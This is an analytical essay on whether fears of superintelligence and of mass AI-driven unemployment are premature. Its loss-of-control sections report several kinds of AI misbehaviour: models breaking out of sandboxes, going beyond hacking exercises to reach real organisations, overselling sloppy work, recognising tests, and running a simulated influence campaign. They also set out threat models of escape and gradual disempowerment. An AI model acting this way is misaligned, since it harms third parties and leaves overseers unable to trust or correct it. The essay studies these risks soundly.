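# Whether fears of superintelligence and mass job loss from AI are premature

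## The two worries and three meanings of "premature"

Two fears recur in public debate about artificial intelligence (AI). One is that people will build machines far more capable than themselves and lose control of them, possibly leading to human extinction. The other is that machines will take over so much paid work that a large part of the workforce cannot find jobs. Many researchers and economists consider both fears premature because today's systems are far from being able to escape human control or replace that many workers. Others point to how fast the systems are improving. The two fears need separate treatment because a machine could put millions of people out of work without being able to escape human control, and one that did escape might come out of a laboratory before most firms had changed how they work.

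### The basic terms

Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard, met by a system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can do. Definitions of AGI differ mainly in whether the system must match an ordinary worker or an expert, so a forecast of AGI is hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which.

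Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that this does not require a machine that is conscious or hates anyone. They trace the danger to a system that pursues a goal more cleverly than the people who specified it. If those people specified the goal badly, the results may be hard to predict and impossible to undo.

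Mass unemployment means joblessness that is well above the level of an ordinary recession and persists because machines do the work. There is no agreed threshold. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a survey of opinion for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, collects some estimates of job losses. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. US Senator Bernie Sanders's office fears that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs over ten years. Both figures count jobs lost to machines, but how much unemployment follows depends on whether the people who lost them find other work, which is more disputed.

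The argument in December 2026 centres on AI agents. An agent is a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more of it) with access to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a place to run code. A person gives it a goal. The model generates a next step, the surrounding software carries it out and feeds back the result, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the job is done. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) thinks superintelligence is many innovations away, but even he says, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that millions of software developers use agents every day. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), reports that AI systems found thousands of unknown security holes in widely used software this year, and that in November a mathematician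 at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Yet people still have to supervise most of this work. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, an essay from May, Thompson (2026) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI "cannot operate without supervision" and could not yet do any 2022 job from start to finish, including customer support.

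### Three claims in one word

A critic who calls a fear premature may mean that the danger is far off, that the evidence does not yet support the fear on any timeline, or that there is nothing useful to do yet, so attention now is wasted. Critics often make these claims together, but none of them implies another.

Suppose a town at the mouth of a river faces three threats. The first is the sea, which measurements show will top the harbour wall in about sixty years. That is far off, but the evidence is good and builders can start raising the wall now. The second is a dam upstream, where a walker has reported a damp patch. If the patch is a leak, the dam could fail this month. Nobody has checked, so the evidence does not support alarm, but a morning's inspection would be well worthwhile. The third is the river, which floods every April. In January nobody doubts the flood or thinks it distant,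 but the town's only defence is sandbags, and any filled in January will rot before the water comes.

Different evidence bears on each claim. Measurements of what AI systems can do, and how quickly that is changing, help to show whether a danger is far off. It is easier to judge whether the evidence supports the fear about jobs than the fear about control. Job losses would build up in monthly employment statistics, and economists could debate the cause as the data came in. There is no record of humanity permanently losing control of an AI system, so the case for that fear has to rest on tests, smaller incidents and reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. The usual reply to the claim that there is nothing useful to do is that preparation takes time.

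Some critics use "premature" in a stronger sense. They think the danger will never come, so they mean that the fear is mistaken, not just early.

### How the charge arose

In early 2015 Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and then moved to the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known version of the charge that these fears are premature. In the interview that became Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. He said the problem was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". The comparison implies both that the problem is distant and that working on it now is futile, which may be why it has lasted.

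AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes a poll published in September 2016 by Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. He asked 193 fellows of the main American association of AI researchers just one question: when would "we" achieve superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field"? Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni treated anything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that experts saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell objected that the survey had not asked about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Etzioni replied that claims about AI risk need data behind them, which moved the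 dispute from when superintelligence would arrive to what evidence there was of a risk.

That same month, a panel of seventeen, including Etzioni, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", though it did expect disruption to human labour. It described a field in which each application took years of specialised research and nothing deserved the name "general purpose", a description that does not fit the models behind today's agents.

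The dispute resumed on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote Coxon's statement that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years. VandeHei and Allen add that nobody was calling AI an imminent threat, and that the fear concerns systems that will soon be able to improve themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that Ng still considers the warnings "much more science fiction than science", and that in 2023 he told a US Senate forum the odds of extinction were about one in 10 million over a century. Hubinger's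 figure is at least a million times higher, for a period a tenth as long, so he and Ng cannot be disagreeing only about dates.

### Who holds what about superintelligence

Williams divides the view that superintelligence is coming soon into three linked predictions. The first is that within a few years, AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, and that this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, will dramatically speed up progress. The second is that the loop will quickly produce superintelligence. The third is that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. A reader can accept the direction of each prediction while doubting its speed and scale.

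Williams takes roughly this approach, under the name "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts that capabilities are rising fast and does not dismiss today's models as fancy autocomplete, confidently predict that progress will soon stall, or assume that human minds depend on something no machine could copy. The sceptic's doubts are about pace and size. Self-improvement may go more slowly, superintelligence may be patchier and weaker, and the effects on society may take longer. Williams counts the psychologist Steven Pinker, Séb Krier and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among the responsible sceptics.

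One of Williams's reasons for doubt is that crazy things rarely happen, so a prediction of the largest and fastest transformation in history, due within a few years, needs very strong support. This objection is more about the strength of the evidence than about how far off superintelligence is. But Williams concedes that no sceptical argument he knows of is conclusive, and that the chance that the other side is right "should weigh heavily on collective decision making". On that view, superintelligence may well be further off than those predicting it think, but attention to it now is still not wasted.

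The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, is harsher, and on different grounds. He accepts that superintelligence will presumably come eventually, but says he has never seen anyone work through carefully how a superintelligent machine with a motive would end up killing every human. He also thinks a decade of doom talk has made matters worse by drawing billions in investment to the companies the warnings are about. If he is right about that, attention to these fears can be harmful as well as wasted.

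### Who holds what about jobs

Tawil sorts the prominent views on employment into three loose camps and reduces their disagreement to when AI will reliably complete many work tasks and how strong the forces that create new jobs are.

| Camp | Some members | When AI will do many work tasks reliably | How strong job creation will be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Dario Amodei; the economist Anton Korinek; Sam Altman of OpenAI | Within 5 to 10 years | Weak: automation outpaces replacement |
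| Patient | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor; the economist Daron Acemoglu | More than 10 years | Moderate: workers move to supervising AI and related tasks |
| Excited | The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan; with conditions, the economist David Autor | Members differ | Strong: AI raises demand for other work and creates new businesses |

The patient camp is the one that explicitly uses the word "premature". It expects AI to change work over several decades, because the systems still fail at long and complex tasks, make errors that people must check for, and fit badly into firms as they are now. According to Tawil, its members regard attempts to limit the development or spread of AI as "premature and likely counterproductive". They do favour better data and targeted improvements to social programmes. So even this camp considers drastic measures premature, but not modest preparation.

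The excited camp mostly disputes the fear itself rather than its timing. Andreessen writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", which would make the fear of mass job loss wrong at any date. Autor is more guarded and says AI could revive middle-class work, depending on how people use it. Tawil adds that the patient and alarmed camps could each be right in turn, if adoption stayed slow for years and a research breakthrough then suddenly removed the obstacles.

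### One worry without the other

Narayanan appears on both lists, as a sceptic about superintelligence and as someone who expects AI's effects on jobs to take time. His essay with Kapoor, "AI as Normal Technology", connects the two positions. Thompson summarises its argument that AI belongs with electricity, the car and the internet, and that its effects will probably follow similar paths. Even normal technologies have displaced workers and been dangerous in their early years.

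Plenty of people separate the two fears, though, as Ng did from the start. In the 2015 interview, his "bigger worry" was that smart machines would displace workers much faster than industrialisation had. Two years later, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he complained that hype about evil AI was hiding the more serious problem of lost jobs. Ng has since become less worried about jobs too. IANS's *AI unlikely to cause mass job losses, reskilling will create opportunities* (2026) reports his view in October that workers who learn new skills will find new openings. It is just as coherent to fear superintelligence but not mass job loss. Dafoe and Russell's 2016 argument concerns only control, and it would hold even if AI never put anyone out of work.

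Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, shows that someone can make the complaint about wasted attention without making the others. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse". But he objected that talk of extinction crowds out everything else, including policies that would encourage firms to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

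## What a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI would require

The fear of losing control of AI describes a chain of events. For a system to escape human correction for good, five things would have to be true:

1. The system can pursue an aim for weeks without human help.
2. Its aim differs from the one its developers intended.
3. People fail to notice this, or notice and fail to correct it.
4. The system gains money, computing power or influence.
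5. It outmatches the people trying to stop it, who have AI of their own.

The scenario fails if any of these conditions is false. Suppose each independently has a 50 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is then about 3 per cent. But the conditions are probably not independent, because a system able to work alone for weeks would also find it easier to earn money and outwit its pursuers. If the first two still have a 50 per cent chance each, and each of the other three becomes 90 per cent likely once those two hold, the chance of all five rises to about 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree on the list and still disagree about the danger.

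### Weeks of work without help

The scenario requires a system that can pursue a goal through setbacks for long enough to build up resources. François Chollet's remark that AI cannot operate without supervision implies that no current system can do this. The closest thing to a direct test comes from METR, an independent organisation best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can finish alone. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading-edge research projects lasting several weeks. It also acknowledged that its tasks were too few and too easy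 to establish the upper limit of the model's abilities.

METR (2026) examined the successor, Mythos 5.2, in September and found substantial improvement on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

An AI may not need a researcher's abilities to cause a catastrophe. A system that only had to steal, copy itself and stay hidden might need less judgment than a scientist does. But people would be trying to shut it down, which researchers rarely face, so misreading a single situation could end the attempt.

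### Aims the developers did not intend

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell traced the danger to badly specified goals. The full catastrophe scenario also requires the wrong goal to be stable, so that the system keeps pursuing it across days and tasks. There is now plenty of evidence that AI agents misbehave, but much less that they do so in pursuit of a lasting aim.

The most serious cases come from hacking exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real outside organisations. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. A fifth case came to light in August at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment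 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic has wavered over whether such incidents show that a model has the wrong goals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company wrote to Congress blaming misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from the letter. Misconfiguration explains how the first four attacks reached real victims, but not the AISI runs, where the connection was intentional. Still, a model that goes too far in a hacking exercise falls short of pursuing a project of its own.

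Controlled tests give a better idea of how common misbehaviour is. In one, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that an agent is supposed to stay inside, and counted how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5, released in June, did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5, released in September, and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the improvement.

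In ordinary use, the faults are more mundane. In April, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described models that do sloppy work on tasks that are hard to check and then oversell it. According to *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, one developer monitored tens of millions of agent runs over five months and found no sabotage or scheming. Even the more common faults, such as deception and getting round restrictions, appeared in less than 1 per cent of traffic. A commenter on the forum copy of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* said many people had thought models might soon start feigning good behaviour in real training runs, but that this had not so far become a substantial problem.

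In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. It is less sure about misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and lists among the report's limitations that this kind may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

### Whether people would notice and correct it

People can repair a system with the wrong aims as long as they can see the problem and switch the system off. AISI responded to its incident roughly as one would hope. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered its test design. By October it could resume most of the paused tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk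 should be transparent*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the year's incidents.

Detecting AI misbehavior has gone less well than correcting it. One of the four break-ins that Anthropic described took place in January, but the company did not find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs but missed a batch in which the models also had internet access. Staff found that batch only while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found nothing else as severe, but it shows how much the checking of AI now depends on AI. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such checking possible are weakening.

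### Gaining resources against people who have AI too

Even a badly behaved system that nobody has noticed does limited harm until it controls something. Leading models run on large numbers of specialised chips, so a copy outside its developer's control would need a continuing supply of money or stolen computing power. Hacking is one way to get both. In an Anthropic test that Pogorelec describes, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published security flaws. Influence over people is harder to measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that a version with reduced safety training planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. But a ranking of models in a simulation is weak evidence about whether such a campaign would deceive real people.

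Defenders have the same tools as attackers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has spent the year using successive Claude models to find and fix its security flaws. Pogorelec quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer there, as saying that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs. But he also said that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many as Mythos 5.1 had, so many flaws must have survived the earlier rounds, where attackers with a newer model than the defenders could find them.

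The newest models exist inside AI companies before anyone outside can use them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* treats the company's internal use of its models as a likelier source of catastrophic harm than use by customers, and the pilot study in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents inside four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). An AI used for defense might share the faults of the AI it defends against. If a flaw in training gave one copy of a model the wrong aims, another copy assigned to watch it could have them too.

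### How METR rates the present risk

Over the past year, Anthropic has slightly raised its rating of the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In September 2026, the *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026) rated it "low rather than very low". The company said the hacking incidents had made it less certain. It kept the rating at low for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

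METR gave a second opinion in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk from Anthropic's models in July was indeed most likely low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

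METR's reason for its rating matters more than the rating itself in judging whether the fear is premature. If the models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to do great harm, the rating will become less reassuring as they improve, and each new release will have to be assessed again. A rating of "low" is also hard to act on without a number, because a one-in-a-thousand chance would be low for most purposes but alarming for a catastrophe.

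The doubts about method arise because models increasingly recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic looked for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice. Anthropic found them in 43 per cent of the records from its automated behaviour audit, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, a reader cannot tell how much of the fall in sandbox-breaking, from 39 per cent to 3.1 per cent, would carry over to real work. Cotra argues more broadly that the science of loss-of-control risk has no settled methods, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests.

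Today's models are probably not capable of a catastrophic escape, which suggests that fears of one are premature in the sense that the danger is not immediate. But the tests are too weak to show that the danger is distant.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to measure the danger of AI by how intelligent the systems are. In their April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are vastly more powerful than people in the Stone Age because they have better technology, not better brains. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as more of that technology, so they think AI systems should be compared with people who use AI. On some tasks, they expect even the best system to have little advantage over those people. They predict, for instance, that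 AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, because the outcome depends so much on chance.

On this view, a system's power consists largely of what people give it, such as permissions, a budget and access to machinery. Alignment research tries to keep a very powerful system from using its power badly. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into keeping it from having that power. They point out that engineers already have many ways to control systems they do not fully trust, such as auditing and monitoring them, installing circuit breakers that halt them when they behave oddly, and restricting each program to the access its job requires. These methods can work even if nobody knows the system's goals. They also expect organisations to try AI on minor tasks before trusting it with serious ones, which would reveal many dangerous flaws early.

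AISI's response to its incident shows how this approach can work. The institute could restrict the internet connection and monitor the runs, so it did not need to fix Mythos 5's aims.

The incidents at Anthropic are less comforting, because the testers had decided that Claude should have no internet access and it had access anyway. If a system's power depends on human decisions, it also depends on people carrying out those decisions correctly in every test and on every customer's computer. The plan of starting with minor tasks has a similar weakness, since it relies on a system behaving the same way however much is at stake, and a model that recognises tests may not.

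Competition is a more serious difficulty because it could lead people to hand over power knowingly. Two firms might use AI to buy supplies. In one, a manager approves every order, which takes time and adds to the wage bill. The other drops the approvals, accepts an occasional bad order and undercuts its rival. The first firm must then drop its approvals too or lose customers. The pressure would be greater between armies, since a commander who waits for approval may lose to one who does not. Somebody has good reasons for each handover, but together the handovers lead to a result nobody chose, in which people no longer make the important decisions.

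Narayanan and Kapoor reply that careless automation is usually bad for business. Cruise, for example, rushed its self-driving cars and collapsed after an accident, while its more cautious rival Waymo fared better. They want regulators to step in where the harm falls on outsiders. This argument is persuasive for accidents that are frequent and easy to trace. But a permanent loss of control would happen at most once, and most of the harm would fall on people who had no dealings with the company responsible, so neither businesses nor regulators could learn from it afterwards.

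Anthropic's own conduct suggests how strong the pressure is. In a list that Mowshowitz reproduces, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks. He also complains that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are under control. Dario Amodei answered that the first was ordinary business and that the policy change gave the company flexibility it needed. He also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it stays at the front. But the training slowdowns Cotra reports suggest that companies can resist the pressure, at least briefly and after a scare.

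Narayanan and Kapoor are right that superior intelligence does not by itself give an AI control over the world. Whether people will keep that control depends on what firms and governments do, and the evidence that they will keep it is mixed.

### Catastrophe by misuse

The conditions above apply to systems that act against human wishes. A system that does what its user asks can also cause a catastrophe if the user wants one. Misuse removes two of the hardest conditions, because a person can supply the aim and the judgment needed to keep a long project on course.

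Hacking is the best-measured form of misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. Sceptics suspected marketing. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review by Anson Ho for the research group Epoch AI, collected the public evidence. Ho found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws, or turn them into working attacks, had jumped to a level about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic's alarm therefore had a basis, but the existing trend would have led to the same ability to exploit flaws by about November.

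Restricting a model delays the spread of dangerous abilities, but the delay may be shrinking. Anthropic's public Fable models block high-risk hacking requests and most biology research, and pass them to weaker models. Nobody can enforce such a block on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months.

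Biological weapons could kill far more people than hacking, but the models are more limited in this area. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but does not think it can replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. Amodei says the company has already seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. In the trials of Mythos 5.2 that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce participants' work with it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

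Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but an email filter or a bank may be able to. This makes good sense for software, where the same tool that finds a flaw can help to fix it, as Mozilla's engineers have shown. Defence is harder in biology, because the human body cannot be patched like software and vaccines take time to make and distribute.

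Even if superintelligence is remote, the misuse of AI makes some catastrophes much closer than extinction. Models on sale today can already help with parts of a serious attack, and the harm would depend on safeguards, the attacker's skill and how well prepared the targets are. Most such attacks would still fall far short of killing everyone, the outcome Jacob Coxon warned of when leaving Anthropic.

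### Losing control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a loss of control in which no system ever has to escape or rebel. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and will fall if all of them stop cooperating. Votes and laws matter too, but people can defend them more easily when they can also withdraw their labour.

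If AI does most of this work more cheaply, that dependence fades. A state that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies can spend their profits lobbying for rules that favor further automation, and AI systems that produce most of the news and entertainment can make the change seem natural. As people lose control of one part of society, it becomes harder for them to use the other parts to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose the ability to steer their societies, and perhaps even to secure what they need to live.

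This argument relies on the same competitive pressure that is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and it doesn't require AI to have hidden aims or make a sudden leap in ability. A system about as good as a competent employee, but cheaper, would be enough to start the process. But AI would also have to spread through most of the economy and government, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. That would give voters time to see what was happening and change the rules, for example by taxing the owners of AI and sharing the proceeds while people still had the power to insist on it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters would act in time, because each step would bring cheaper goods and better services, and no single step would look like the moment to stop.

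## What mass unemployment from AI would require

Gradual disempowerment starts with machines doing most paid work. That need not leave most people jobless, because machines have been taking over work for two centuries, and most of the people they displaced, or their children, eventually found other work. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) defines persistent mass unemployment as unemployment "on the scale of 2009-13 or worse" that lasts longer than it did then. US unemployment peaked at 10 per cent in those years. Berger is reasonably confident that AI will not cause this, though he expects a long series of sudden and often unpleasant changes in particular occupations.

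### From tasks to jobs

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. When machines take over some of them, whether anyone loses a job depends on the remaining tasks and on how much of the product people want to buy. Suppose an insurance company employs 100 people to settle claims. They read documents, check policies, call customers, negotiate with garages and decide what to pay.

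Suppose that 60 per cent of an employer's staff time goes on tasks that are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or speed them up. That figure is only an upper limit on how much of the work AI will change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which reviews the research, reports that a language model helps with most exposed tasks only after someone has built extra software or reorganised the work around it. Skills for which AI is visibly in use account for 2.2 per cent of wages, and the skills it could technically cover account for about five times as much.

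The change also has to be worthwhile for the company. If an AI system reads invoices cheaply but makes expensive mistakes, a clerk must reread every invoice and the company saves nothing. Suppose AI is worth using for half of the exposed time and saves 60 per cent of that half, with the rest spent on checking. The company then needs 18 per cent fewer hours of work.

At first nobody loses a job, because the time saved is spread across 100 people, who each gain about seven hours a week and may spend them on harder claims or longer phone calls. To cut its wage bill, the company has to reassign duties so that 82 people can do the work of 100. If competition then forces it to lower premiums, more people will buy insurance and make claims. With 10 per cent more claims, the company needs 90 people. The other ten have to look for work elsewhere, perhaps in an occupation that AI helped to create.

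The same steps apply to any trade. Let *E* be the share of working time that is exposed, *P* the share of that time worth automating, *S* the share of it that AI saves, and *g* the growth in output that follows from lower prices. Once firms have reorganised, employment in the trade will be

(1 − *E* × *P* × *S*) × (1 + *g*)

times what it was. In the insurance company, this is 0.82 × 1.1, or about 0.9.

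For total employment to fall far and stay low, *E*, *P* and *S* would have to be large across most of the economy at about the same time. Firms would have to reorganise faster than workers could move. Demand would have to grow too little to offset the lost jobs, and new kinds of work would have to be scarce or also go to machines. Something would also have to stop displaced workers from getting jobs by accepting lower pay.

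### Acemoglu's estimate, then and now

In April 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared a Nobel prize later that year, used the first of these steps to estimate how much AI would raise productivity. The published version is Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds that when some tasks become cheaper, the gain to the whole economy roughly equals those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the saving on them. Acemoglu's inputs were:

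20% of tasks exposed × 23% of those worth automating × 14.4% average cost saving = 0.66%

Acemoglu's estimate is for the total gain over ten years, which works out at less than 0.07 per cent a year. He based the cost saving on experiments in which AI cut labour costs by an average of 27 per cent, and labour makes up just over half the cost of the affected tasks. People often cite the estimate as 0.7 per cent because the abstract of the first draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave 0.71. Acemoglu thought even his estimate might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. Allowing for harder tasks brought the figure down to about half a per cent.

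The inputs are out of date. The exposure figure dates from 2023, before agents could do much. The 23 per cent comes from research on when it would pay to replace human inspection with computer vision, and there is no strong reason to expect the same share for language models. The experiments tested early writing and customer-support assistants. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more basic objection that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. His formula counts savings on existing tasks, so it misses any new products or faster scientific progress. This omission is serious in a growth forecast but matters less for the fear of job loss, because new products usually create work.

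The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) kept Acemoglu's framework and updated the inputs. It counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), Penn Wharton's researchers assume that AI affects about 10 per cent of the economy in the short run and 15 per cent within two decades. They put the saving on labour at 25 per cent, rising to perhaps 40 per cent as the tools improve.

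The table applies Acemoglu's formula to these inputs, using his figure for labour's share of costs. The last row is a guess, meant to be generous about what agents can do in 2026. It doubles Acemoglu's exposure figure to 40 per cent, treats half of that as worth automating, and assumes that agents save 60 per cent of the labour. Nobody has measured these inputs for the whole economy. The final column is the product of the first two and shows roughly how much labour firms would no longer need if their sales did not grow.

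| Inputs | Share of economy affected | Saving on labour | Productivity gain | Labour no longer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% | 1.2% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, short run | 10% | 25% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, later | 15% | 40% | 3.2% | 6% |
| Generous guess for agents | 20% | 60% | 6.4% | 12% |

With Acemoglu's inputs, the job losses would be hard to notice over a decade. With the generous inputs, they would exceed the unemployment peak of 2009–13, but only if none of the displaced workers found other jobs. The argument about mass unemployment therefore depends heavily on what happens after firms save the labour, which this formula does not cover.

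*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives a far higher estimate, that language models would raise productivity by about 20 per cent over ten years. It tested newer models on consulting, data analysis and management tasks and projected further improvement. The calculation assumes that AI makes people 175 per cent more productive at the affected tasks. But someone who gets 175 per cent more done needs 64 per cent less time for the same work, so a firm can save at most 64 per cent. With that saving, the same formula gives about 7 per cent, close to the last row of the table.

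Forecasts of growth vary even more widely. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), the Stanford economist Nick Bloom compared Acemoglu's forecast of half a per cent over a decade with Dario Amodei's of 10 to 20 per cent a year. Official statistics cannot yet show which is more accurate. US productivity has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s, but Syverson (2026) notes that the acceleration began when investment in AI was still small, so AI is unlikely to have been the only initial cause.

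Acemoglu has changed his mind about the technology more than about jobs. A revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that he acknowledged in October 2026 that agents had arrived sooner than he expected, but maintained that firms were slow to use them. In July he still expected AI to be able to replace people completely in less than 5 per cent of work over the next ten years, a forecast he made in "Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right", which the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) published in translation.

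### Why partial automation may not cut jobs

Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to produce a contract, nine for research and drafting and one for advising the client. If AI does the first nine hours' work for almost nothing, the lawyer can handle ten contracts in the time that one used to take. The hour of advice then limits how many contracts the firm can complete. Each hour of the lawyer's time now yields ten times as much, so the firm has good reason to keep the lawyer and perhaps pay them more.

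*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job". But a law firm in that position can keep all its lawyers busy only if clients want ten times as many contracts. If AI then automates 90 per cent of the remaining work, demand has to grow tenfold again.

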